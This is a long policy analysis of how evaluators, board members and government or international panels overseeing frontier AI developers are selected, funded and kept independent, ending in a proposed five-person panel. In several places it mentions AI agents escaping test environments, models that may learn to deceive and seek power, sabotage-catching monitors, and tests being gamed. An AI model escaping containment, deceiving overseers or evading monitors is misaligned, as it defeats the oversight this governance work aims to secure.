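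OpenAI has promised more than Anthropic has promised any government. California can take a dispute over its agreement with OpenAI to court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity.

Campaigners had pressed both attorneys general to intervene. After the attorneys general did so, OpenAI dropped its original plan, under which the nonprofit would have lost control. Bracy (2026) claims some of the credit in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. This is probably the closest critics have come to shaping a frontier developer's board. They influenced the rules through officials whom voters can remove, but they did not influence the choice of directors.

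The main weakness of the arrangement is that the OpenAI Foundation and the company it is supposed to supervise have nearly the same board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard marking a year since the deal, counts 11 Foundation directors, nine of whom are also directors of the company and so supervise themselves. California's remedy was annual training in which outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer remind the directors that their duty is to the mission.

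The Safety and Security Committee was less independent at first. OpenAI listed Altman as a member when Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who now chairs the committee, joined in 2024. Altman left the committee that September. A legal commentator told LAist that the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the 2025 deal.

Outsiders can't easily tell how active the committee has been. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask the company to delay a release until safeguards were added, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. The committee could publish a yearly count of delayed releases without giving away secrets.

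Power over releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the experimental models involved. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so it could have demanded a safer test environment. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, a lawsuit against both the company and the Foundation, alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of trouble for weeks. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Part-time directors can't act on warnings that the company's staff missed or didn't pass on.

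### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026, seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed that attack, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he had joined it.

Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, from 2017 to 2021. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and which most chatbots now use. He then founded ARC. In 2024 he gave up his seat on Anthropic's trust to work for the American government's AI safety institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

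Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, praised his work as "rigorous and focused on the hardest questions". The Foundation called him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate.

Christiano (2026) was gloomier in his own announcement, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He warns that AI may soon automate AI research and improve itself very quickly, and that developers still train models to maximize reward, which might teach the models to deceive people and seek power. He puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, though he stresses that these are rough personal estimates. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make the risk acceptable.

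Christiano wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". If someone believes his estimates, they could reasonably give up some independence for a small chance of changing OpenAI's decisions.

*OpenAI Report Card* says the appointment looks more like public relations than good governance. It came during an uproar over safety, seven weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who was not on the company's board. The timing does suggest that OpenAI was not in a hurry. But the deadline explains only why it appointed somebody. OpenAI could have met the condition by appointing a retired banker, but it chose a man who says publicly that the company is not doing enough. That choice may also have been good publicity, since few people would have been more credible.

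Some AI safety researchers were dismayed instead by Christiano's ties to OpenAI. One gave up membership of Constellation, the research centre where METR works, arguing that such ties had made researchers, including Christiano, less candid. Others asked about the agreement he signed when he left OpenAI in 2021, which he had not discussed publicly before. He confirmed that it was the company's standard agreement, which barred departing staff from disparaging OpenAI, but disputed his critics' reading of its terms. He also said he owns no OpenAI shares.

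Christiano has also drawn the opposite objection. In 2024 VentureBeat reported that some staff at the government agency about to hire him had threatened to resign over his links to effective altruism.

He also has two conflicts of interest. The first is that he still works for the government. He will stay out of all matters concerning OpenAI and all model evaluations there, so officials have lost one of their best evaluators for that work. The second is that the safety committee hears complaints about OpenAI from assessors, including METR, where his wife, Ajeya Cotra, works. The Foundation's announcement deals with the first conflict but doesn't mention the second.

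### Influence or cover

The case for putting critics on boards is that a director hears about problems early and can ask awkward questions before the company commits itself. Other directors may concede a point that matters to one member if they lose little by it. A well-known critic can also threaten to leave. If Christiano resigned and said why, California's attorney general would certainly notice, and OpenAI's management knows this.

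Part of the case against is that Kolter and Christiano could be outvoted. Before Christiano joined, the safety committee had four publicly named members: Kolter, D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. If all of them are still there, directors of the company outnumber Kolter and Christiano three to two. On the full board, the two would be outnumbered nine to two. The other directors must also put the mission first on safety questions, but they may sincerely believe that a release serves it.

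*Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, offers some evidence on what a minority of board seats can achieve. It compares German companies that had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards with similar companies that did not have to, because of a 1994 change in the law. The workers' directors did not raise wages, which might have been expected to be their first aim, but the companies did invest more, so the seats seem to have had some effect. Safety directors may likewise have more success with policies their colleagues can be persuaded to like than with ones that cost the company money.

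Credibility is harder to measure. OpenAI benefited from Christiano's reputation the day it announced his appointment, while any benefit to safety will come later and mostly out of public view. He asked people not to treat his appointment as evidence that OpenAI is safe, but many who saw the headline will not have read his statement.

A knowledgeable critic probably does more good on OpenAI's safety committee than outside it, mainly because the committee has a legal power that no outside evaluator has. Toner's experience suggests that such a director should decide in advance what they would resign over and what they could then tell the public. It would help if OpenAI let committee members publish a dissent, with technical secrets removed, when they lose a vote on a release. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether a director is winning or losing arguments within the committee.

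## Expert panels appointed by governments

The main attraction of letting governments appoint the arbiters is that many critics of Anthropic and OpenAI can vote for a government but not for the companies' directors. A company can't dismiss a panel it didn't appoint, and it usually doesn't pay the members. But someone in the government still has to choose the members, and people who distrust that person will probably distrust the panel too.

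### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the accord asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models. First, a company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives everyone's reports and makes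 sure the company fixes the problems.

Listed companies handle their accounts similarly, with internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee, but the law defines when an accountant or a director counts as independent. Mascellino's account of the accord includes no such definition, and no rule on who pays the auditor or what it may publish. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they may end up setting these rules themselves. Anthropic's terms for METR and OpenAI's for Transluce differ a great deal, yet both could satisfy the accord.

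The accord has no penalties and no timetable. Trump called it "morally binding", and safety advocates replied that this does not make it enforceable (The News International, 2026, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*). Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the pact only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The promise may still have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can take action against companies that deceive consumers. A company that claimed an independent audit it never had might be a target, if the FTC were willing to bring a case.

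### Trump's ten-person board

After the signing, Trump said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and that he would consult the industry before naming someone to oversee the accord (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He named no candidates, and The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026) reported that he was still considering the board. As of early December there was no public sign that he had appointed it.

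He appointed a group of officials instead. On 4 October he chose four people to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", which seems to have taken the board's place:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is the chair. He ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, so he knows something about auditors.
- Andrew Ferguson is the chairman of the FTC.
- Emil Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer.
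- Scott Kupor runs the government's personnel office. He used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump said it would reach out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026), so critics may be consulted even though none of them are members.

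A task force of senior officials can be useful because its members can get a company's attention. But it isn't an independent panel, since they all work for the administration. Stan points out that it has no budget or legal authority. One of its leaders, Ferguson, also has an awkward second role as head of the FTC, which is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over AI agents that escaped their test environments. The investigation may well be justified, but it means that METR now has to worry about offending the government as well as the companies that gave it access.

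The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, or until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord, and Michael is building a system for companies to report hacks and other incidents. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". They did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting.

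The administration did commission a study of AI risk, including "model control and accountability", from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). This is the closest it has come to asking an expert panel. But the council's first 13 members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who both signed the accord, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin (White House, 2026, *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors*). Sacks was one of two co-chairs. Nearly all the members were current or former chief executives, and only one was a university scientist (Taylor, 2026, *White House Announces PCAST Members*). In Trump's first term, eight of the council's 15 members were university scientists and only two were chief executives.

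The council can have up to 24 members, so later appointments could change the balance. Unless they do, two people whose companies promised to control their models will help advise the government on how well companies do so. METR's ties to Anthropic look weaker than these members' ties to their own companies.

Critics will also look at who makes the appointments. Ten days before the signing, Trump promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry (Ma, 2026, *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*). He has called the fear that AI might threaten human existence a hoax, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force," says he won't allow slowdown*. The Straits Times notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. This doesn't prove that the task force will be lenient. Its warning to the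 companies was fairly stern, and leniency could be unpopular, since 73% of respondents in a September poll worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. But someone who thinks METR is too close to Anthropic is unlikely to see the task force as a neutral alternative.

### The European Union's scientific panel

The European Union set the rules for its expert panel in law before choosing the members. Article 68 of the AI Act, which took effect in 2024, requires the European Commission to set up a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises makers of general-purpose models.

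Experts apply to join the panel. In June 2025 the Commission published an open call, with a September deadline, for up to 60 people to serve renewable two-year terms. It asked for a doctorate or equivalent experience, and knowledge of subjects such as model evaluation, cybersecurity and the measurement of computing power. The Commission makes the final choice, so neither the companies nor their critics appoint any members.

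Members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The Act defines a provider broadly, as anyone who develops AI and offers it under their own name, even for free. This rules out an OpenAI employee, and it could make it harder for an academic whose university releases models to qualify. Members must also publish a declaration of their interests and may not take instructions from anyone, including their own government.

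Like the FRONTIER Act's rules for IVOs, these limits cover ties to industry but miss ties to the AI safety movement, because a charity that funds safety research is not normally a provider. A critic could learn of a member's grants from the declaration, but the Act doesn't give outsiders a procedure for challenging the appointment.

The balance rules have a similar gap. The Act requires fair representation by gender and geography, and the Commission's rules reserve most seats for Europeans. A panel could meet both requirements and still consist entirely of people who think AI will probably cause a catastrophe, or entirely of people who think the idea is silly. Balancing nationalities made sense on the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal because the dispute was between two nations, but the dispute over AI evaluators is mostly between people in the same countries who hold different beliefs.

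The panel's main power is the "qualified alert". The panel can send one to the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, or that it belongs in the Act's category of models with systemic risk, whose makers have extra duties. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. The Commission may then demand documents from the company, test the model itself, or appoint outside experts, including members of the panel, to test it. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information the panel needs.

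No evaluator inside Anthropic or OpenAI has anything like this. A company can't cancel an official investigation halfway through, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine one that refuses to cooperate. However, the Commission doesn't have to act on an alert. It wants Europe to have a thriving AI industry, and it has to deal with an American government that dislikes European rules for American companies. If it ignored an alert for one of those reasons, the experts' independence would make little difference. It would help if the Commission had to publish its reasons whenever it decided not to act.

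### The United Nations' forty scientists

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, by a resolution it adopted without a vote. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The secretary-general, António Guterres, held an open call, and more than 2,600 people applied. He had to consider governments' nominations and balance his list of candidates by expertise, region and gender, but no government had a seat reserved for it to fill. The General Assembly then appointed his 40 candidates as a group.

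No more than two of the panel's 40 members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff can't serve. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, but working in the industry doesn't disqualify them. One of the two Chinese members is Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud business. The two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are university computer scientists. The panel also includes Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning and one of the best-known people warning about AI catastrophe, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Critics on either side could easily object to individual members, but they would have trouble arguing that one faction had taken over the panel.

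In February 2026, 117 countries in the General Assembly voted for the list. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 countries didn't vote. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said that governing AI was not a matter for the UN to dictate.

This was mainly an objection to the UN having such a panel at all, so Guterres could not have answered it by choosing different scientists. The objection also seems excessive given what the panel can do. It summarises existing research in an annual report, which must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. It covers only non-military AI and has no right to enter a company or see an unreleased model. Its weak powers probably made it easier for 117 governments to agree on the 40 members. They might have fought much harder over the membership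 if the panel could stop a product from going on sale.

### The case for public auditors

These panels meet occasionally to give advice. Having government staff do the auditing would be a stronger form of public involvement. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) argued for this in *Public vs Private Bodies*, written when governments were just setting up their first AI safety institutes. They studied nine auditing regimes, mostly American, in fields including aircraft, radio equipment, company accounts and medical software.

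"Public vs Private Bodies: Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations and Audits?" compares nine auditing regimes and divides an audit into three steps, which are designing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. In aviation, public bodies were heavily involved in all three. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collected and judged the evidence, and the public body only judged the auditors. Across the nine regimes, governments tended to do more when the information was sensitive, checking a company's claims was expensive, the risks were uncertain, and a failure could hurt people outside the company. They also did more in industries with only a few firms.

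Frontier AI meets all of these conditions. Stein and colleagues therefore recommended that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Under public supervision, private firms could run tests that need only a model's answers and audit a company's management and security. They estimated very roughly that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. It could pay them from a mix of taxes and industry fees.

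The argument about secrets is probably the most persuasive one for government auditors. An auditor bound by laws that punish leaks could read the kind of material that Anthropic redacted from METR's November assessment and act on it without publishing anything. The public would still have to take the auditor's word, but the company could not limit what the auditor saw.

The nine cases are weaker evidence that public auditing works because, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge, the cases show who audits what but don't measure how well the audits work. Governments may take charge of dangerous industries because voters expect them to, whether or not governments do it well.

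A public auditor with strong legal powers may still rely on the company it oversees for people who understand the technology, as happened in aviation. America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated much of the approval of Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing employees who acted on the agency's behalf. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. After the second crash, Daniel Elwell, the agency's acting head, told senators that doing all such work itself would take the FAA roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

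### Political control

A government can also choose experts to get the answer it wants. In 2001 a lobbyist for the oil company ExxonMobil sent the White House a memo asking whether the United States could have Robert Watson replaced as chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. The following year the Bush administration backed Rajendra Pachauri for the post, and he won. Many developing countries also wanted Pachauri, an Indian, so the memo may not have decided the outcome. But scientists understandably thought Watson had lost his job for being outspoken.

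Rules about independence can serve the same purpose. In 2017 Scott Pruitt, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred scientists who held the agency's research grants from sitting on its advisory panels, arguing that the grants compromised them. Scientists employed by companies the agency regulated could still serve. A court struck the policy down in 2020. The Biden administration dismissed the members of two important panels in 2021 to replace them, and the Trump administration dismissed their successors in 2025.

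The same could easily happen to an AI panel. A rule against anyone who had taken money linked to effective altruism would remove many of the people most worried about catastrophe and leave people friendly to the industry in place, while looking like an ordinary conflict-of-interest rule. A later government could do the reverse by banning anyone who had ever worked for a developer.

Fixed terms are the usual protection against dismissal, but they have become less reliable in the United States. Congress gave members of the Federal Trade Commission seven-year terms and limited each party to three of the five seats. In March 2025, Trump dismissed the two Democrats. The Supreme Court let him keep one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, out of her job while it considered her case. A panel created only by a presidential announcement has far less protection than the commission had.

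### Expertise and pay

Governments that want good AI auditors have to compete with AI developers to hire them. Most American civil servants can't earn more than about $200,000 a year, while a frontier developer may offer an experienced researcher several times as much, plus shares.

Governments can recruit AI experts even though the industry pays more. Britain's AI Security Institute pays its technical staff much more than most civil servants get, and has recruited people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some researchers will accept less money for interesting work and access to unreleased models. But a public body that hires from the companies brings in people with the same friendships and old loyalties that critics dislike in METR, and its staff may later return to the industry for a large raise.

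The EU and UN panels avoid the salary problem by appointing experts who keep their main jobs. This works for reading research and giving advice, but a professor with a few days to spare can't go through months of training records. If the EU's panel sends an alert about a model, full-time staff will still have to investigate it, and the Commission will have to recruit them from the same small field.

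## Which selection rules would carry over to frontier AI

The table compares ten of the arrangements described so far. The Gujarat row describes the reformed audits. A dash marks a point that is unclear or doesn't apply.

| Arbiter | Who nominates | Who may refuse | On deadlock | Who pays | Term | Who can remove | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Either side | No appointment | METR's donors | — | Either side can end it | Findings, less redactions in set categories |
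| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, for each team member | No appointment | Transluce's donors; OpenAI covers computing | Six weeks | OpenAI, in practice | Findings on released models, less redactions |
| ICSID arbitrators | Each side names one; both choose the president | Either side, by a challenge with reasons | ICSID's Chair appoints | Both sides, through ICSID | One case | The other arbitrators or the Chair | The award, or extracts if a side objects |
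| WTO Appellate Body | Member governments | Any member government | Seat stays empty | The WTO | Four years, renewable once | Any member can block a second term | Full rulings |
| IAEA inspectors | The director general | The inspected state, without reasons | The agency proposes someone else | Member states | About seven years | The inspected state, without reasons | Little, without the state's consent |
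| Oversight Board | The board itself (at first, Facebook) | Trustees whom Meta selects | Seat stays empty | Meta, through a trust | Three years, up to nine in all | The same trustees, for misconduct | Full decisions |
| Adversarial collaboration | Both opponents | Either opponent | No arbiter | The project's funder | One project | — | All results, even if one side withdraws |
| Gujarat's auditors | Random assignment | Nobody | Cannot arise | A central fund | Yearly audits | The regulator, for false reports | Reports go to the plant and the regulator |
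| Anthropic's trustees | Existing trustees, consulting Anthropic | — | Seat stays empty | — | One year, renewable | Founders and employees together can overrule the trust | — |
| EU scientific panel | Experts apply | European Commission | The Commission decides | Public funds | Two years, renewable | — | Members' interests; alerts go to the AI Office |

ICSID's Chair is the only outsider in the table who can fill a seat when opposed sides cannot agree. Most of the other arrangements avoid deadlock by letting one party choose, which is quick but gives its opponents no say. Where nobody is required to fill a vacancy, it can last for months or years, so anyone who prefers a weak arbiter can get one by doing nothing. A deadline with a default appointment is therefore probably the most useful rule to borrow.

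Who can remove an arbiter seems to matter more than who pays, although critics of evaluators talk a lot about money. The parties to an arbitration pay for it, but neither can remove an arbitrator who is about to rule against them. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but Anthropic can still end METR's access.

The list of evaluation reports in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* illustrates how much evaluators depend on developers' permission. METR produced 12 of the 15 reports in partnership with a developer. The other three concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

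The Oversight Board and the WTO publish full rulings, but they mostly judge social media posts and trade laws that anyone can read. Nuclear inspectors see secrets and can publish little because they report to a board of governments that can act on what they find. AI evaluators also see secrets, but they mostly have to rely on public reaction to get their findings acted on.

### What is different about AI

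Opponents choose an arbiter together only in arbitration and adversarial collaboration, so these are the obvious models for AI. Both require opponents who can sign an agreement, and nobody can sign one for all of AI's critics. A realistic rule would therefore bind the developer, give its critics a say in choosing the arbiter, and leave them free to complain about the result.

Experts whose ties don't overlap are also hard to find. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, looks at the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the AEF-1 standard. Bak-Coleman is unsympathetic to the AI safety movement and dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims". He found the same people at several organisations. One of METR's board members was a founding adviser to Transluce. The head of Guidelight, another Forum member, used to advise OpenAI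 on policy, ran the AI programme at a philanthropic organisation, and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute.

According to Curi, AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. That is a fair defence of any one person but a weaker defence of a panel, because people who have worked together for years may not form independent opinions.

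A judge can usually answer accusations of bias by giving reasons, but secrecy may prevent an AI arbiter from publishing good reasons, as happened with METR's redacted report in November. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR conceded that its working relationships with the companies had influenced the process and which redactions it contested, a choice readers can't check.

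AI arbiters also lack a standard as definite as the contract an arbitrator interprets or the legal limit a pollution auditor applies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that most AI risk management standards predate frontier models and deal with narrower systems. It finds little stable scientific consensus and warns that some new safety practices may undermine established ways of managing risk.

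### An illustration: five people and one training run

Suppose a developer has promised not to start its next large training run until its monitoring system catches at least 95 of 100 acts of sabotage in realistic tests. The system watches AI agents working inside the company, and testers tell an agent to attempt the sabotage. The catches are easy to count, but people will argue about whether the tests are realistic, because a company could pass by testing only clumsy sabotage. Five people decide whether the developer has met the condition, and the developer has agreed not to start the run until they say yes.

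Existing eligibility rules leave gaps. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He imagines an evaluator whose sister works at the company he is evaluating and offers him a job there at four times his salary.

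People may not serve on this panel if they own shares in a developer, have worked or consulted for one in the past year, or are discussing a job with one. Their opinions about AI do not disqualify them. Members must declare their grants, close relationships, and their main donors' stakes in AI companies. No more than two members may depend on the same funder.

The developer could object that these rules exclude the people who best understand current training methods. A critic worried about loss of control would point out that they also exclude anyone who has just left a developer over safety, including the three researchers OpenAI dismissed. A sceptic of AI risk would say the panel could still include people whose careers depend on AI being dangerous. The developer has the strongest point, and the panel would need technical staff to supply the missing expertise.

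**Nomination.** The developer names one member. Groups worried about loss of control name another, and groups that doubt this risk or care more about present harms name a third. Any group may take part if it has existed for at least two years and discloses its main funders. The groups in each camp choose their nominee by vote.

The developer would complain that its critics get two seats to its one. The loss-of-control critic would expect the sceptics' nominee to side with the company, giving the developer's side the majority. These complaints can't both be right. The sceptic has a better complaint, because someone who thinks AI is overhyped must share a seat with campaigners who think it is already doing terrible damage.

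**Strikes.** An appointing authority lists nine candidates for the last two seats, including the chair's. Each of the three camps may strike two names and ranks the rest, as in strike and rank. Together they can strike at most six, so at least three candidates remain, and the authority appoints the two with the best combined rankings.

The developer might fear that its critics would use their four strikes on anyone who had ever worked in industry. The critics might reply that the developer knows the candidates better and would strike the two sharpest engineers. Publishing each candidate's interests and past rulings would help, but it wouldn't satisfy a sceptic who thought all nine names came from the same social circle.

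**Default appointments.** The head of the Permanent Court of Arbitration could be the appointing authority, because the office already has a similar role under the UNCITRAL rules and has no obvious stake in AI. The authority would fill any seat still empty after 30 days. If the groups in one camp couldn't agree on an arbiter, the authority would have to choose from the names they put forward, so the camp would still get an arbiter that one of its own groups had nominated.

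An American developer, and probably its government, would dislike a foreign official deciding who reads its secrets. The loss-of-control critic would worry that the official would choose respectable people who had never stopped anything. The sceptic would predict that an official who knew little about AI would ask famous AI researchers to suggest candidates. The official could avoid relying only on those suggestions by also looking for people who have investigated plane crashes or inspected chemical plants.

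**Funding.** Every frontier developer would pay into a common fund in proportion to its spending on training, so no arbiter's fee would depend on the company under review. At $2,000 a day for 40 days, five arbiters would cost $400,000 for one decision, and staff and computing would cost more.

Developers could resent paying people their opponents had nominated. Critics could point out that the money still comes from the industry, which could lobby to shrink the fund after an unwelcome ruling. Sceptics would object that the fund gives a steady income to people who look for danger. A fixed levy that no panel member helped to set would partly answer all three objections.

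**Terms.** Members serve a single two-year term and rule on every run the promise covers during it. They can't work for a developer for a year afterwards. Only the appointing authority can remove them, for misconduct or an undisclosed conflict of interest.

If a permanent panel's members served two-year terms, the developer might be stuck with one who was slow or didn't understand the evidence. Two years is also long enough for members to make friends at the company, which would bother the critic. The sceptic would expect a permanent panel to create unnecessary work. A new panel for each run would avoid the last two problems, but the three camps would have to fight over its membership every time.

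The panel publishes its ruling, each member's vote, and an account of every refusal. The account lists who struck which candidate, which documents or interviews the developer refused, and what kind of information it redacted. The panel also states whether each gap affected its decision.

The developer could say that even a list of redactions shows rivals where to look. The loss-of-control critic would answer that a list of missing evidence is a poor substitute for the evidence. If the panel ruled against the developer, the sceptic would see an expensive delay over a danger they weren't allowed to examine. These rules also wouldn't establish whether 95 out of 100 was a sensible threshold.

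### Cotra's case for public evidence

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the debate about auditors is premature. She thinks third parties could usefully verify companies' safety claims, but doubts that the claims are precise enough yet. She wrote the essay in a personal capacity in September, six weeks before her METR colleagues published their redacted assessment of Anthropic.

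Her argument starts from the fact that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may have only taught their models to do well on those tests. How soon AI could start improving itself is also very uncertain, so even forecasts for the next few months are unreliable.

Cotra thinks reducing the risk to an acceptable level will probably take shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and between countries. People can't write such standards without knowing how large the risk is now, what companies are doing about it and how well that works. She therefore wants outside investigators to behave more like scientists than auditors. They would form hypotheses about risk, look for creative ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as they could. Other people would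 still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but could judge for themselves what the evidence meant.

She expects three benefits. Companies would learn safety methods from one another, which they mostly do through publications because sharing methods privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast than company employees do, could join the argument. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators, so a company would find it harder to get away with using a friendly one.

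If sceptics can read the published evidence and reach their own conclusion, an evaluator's friendships and grants matter less to them, so the selection rules become less important. But publication helps most with people who have the skills and time to read a technical report. A parents' group would still have to decide which expert to believe.

Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* makes the related argument that companies themselves should focus on publishing risk reports. A risk report gathers the evidence about how dangerous the situation is, whereas a safety case, which OpenAI wants its assessors to check, argues for a conclusion the company wants to reach.

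Anthropic has a narrower aim than Cotra. It wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does, while keeping dangerous or commercially sensitive details private. Another reason to be careful about publishing details is that future models may train on descriptions of the monitors meant to catch them.

But secrecy is the default now. In *total research transparency would be nice*, written in July, Cotra complains that evaluators have to justify in advance "every scrap of information" they want to publish. The *ai 2040 transparency plan* would instead make almost all algorithmic secrets, experiments and training runs public immediately. Its main argument is that governments and companies would make better decisions, and it adds that they would find it harder to abuse their power. That might work if every major developer had to do it at once, but a company that did it alone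 would mostly be helping its rivals.

A sensible compromise would base how long information stays secret on what it reveals. A developer could immediately publish how often its safeguards failed and how the evaluators tested them, since this reveals little about how to build a model. It could keep training methods secret for a year or so, by which time competitors would have found many of them anyway. Instructions for defeating a safeguard could stay secret for as long as they worked. The developer would then have to explain each redaction, instead of the evaluator having to justify each sentence.

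Cotra is right that a yes or no from five people would be a poor foundation for a standard. But companies will start training runs before the science is settled, and somebody will decide whether each one is safe enough. At present, the company usually decides. A panel that published most of its evidence would at least provide material for building a standard. Cotra accepts that investigators can't publish everything. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack included an appendix on methods but left out the prompts and code the team used.

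### Several evaluators and dissenting reports

When the evidence has to stay secret, several evaluators with different sympathies could examine it separately. If a team that fears catastrophe and a team that thinks the fear is unfounded both found the monitoring inadequate, few people could blame the result on ideology. If the teams disagreed, readers would at least learn which points were in dispute.

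This works only if the teams answer the same question. OpenAI's four assessors mostly have separate questions, so they will have few chances to contradict one another. The teams also need to make different mistakes. If two evaluators each have a 20% chance of missing a fault and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 4% of the time. If they learned the same methods from the same colleagues, that figure could be close to 20%. Bak-Coleman's list of shared staff and funders is therefore a reason to look beyond the Forum for the second team.

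With two teams, the developer would have to show its secrets to twice as many people, but it could limit this problem by keeping both teams on its premises. It could also quote whichever team's report it preferred, though agreeing to publish the two reports together would limit this.

Dissenting reports are cheaper, because one panel can produce them. The developer would have the same redaction rights over a dissent as over the ruling, so it couldn't cut one more heavily than the other. Members would sometimes dissent in favour of whoever nominated them, as arbitrators do, and readers would discount those dissents. Readers would learn more when the developer's nominee found against the developer, or when the loss-of-control groups' nominee agreed that the run could go ahead. That is a good reason to publish individual votes even when nobody writes a dissent.

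### Keeping the tests from the developer

Developers worry about what evaluators will see, but evaluators also need to keep their test questions private. A developer that knows the questions could train its model on them, deliberately or by accident. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private.

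They compare it to the Volkswagen scandal. Software in some of the company's cars used the steering wheel's position, the speed, the running time and the air pressure to recognise an official emissions test, and ran the pollution controls properly only during the test. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when an evaluator is testing its model and it controls the computers the model runs on. It could also let the evaluator test one version of a model and release another.

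Evaluators usually reach a model through the developer's own servers, so the developer could record every question. Some developers offer not to keep such records, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. Because their questions could be recorded, the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test kept the fully private ones away from OpenAI's o3 model and used a "semi-private" set instead. Embedding evaluators at the developer may make the problem worse, since METR's staff at Anthropic work on company laptops.

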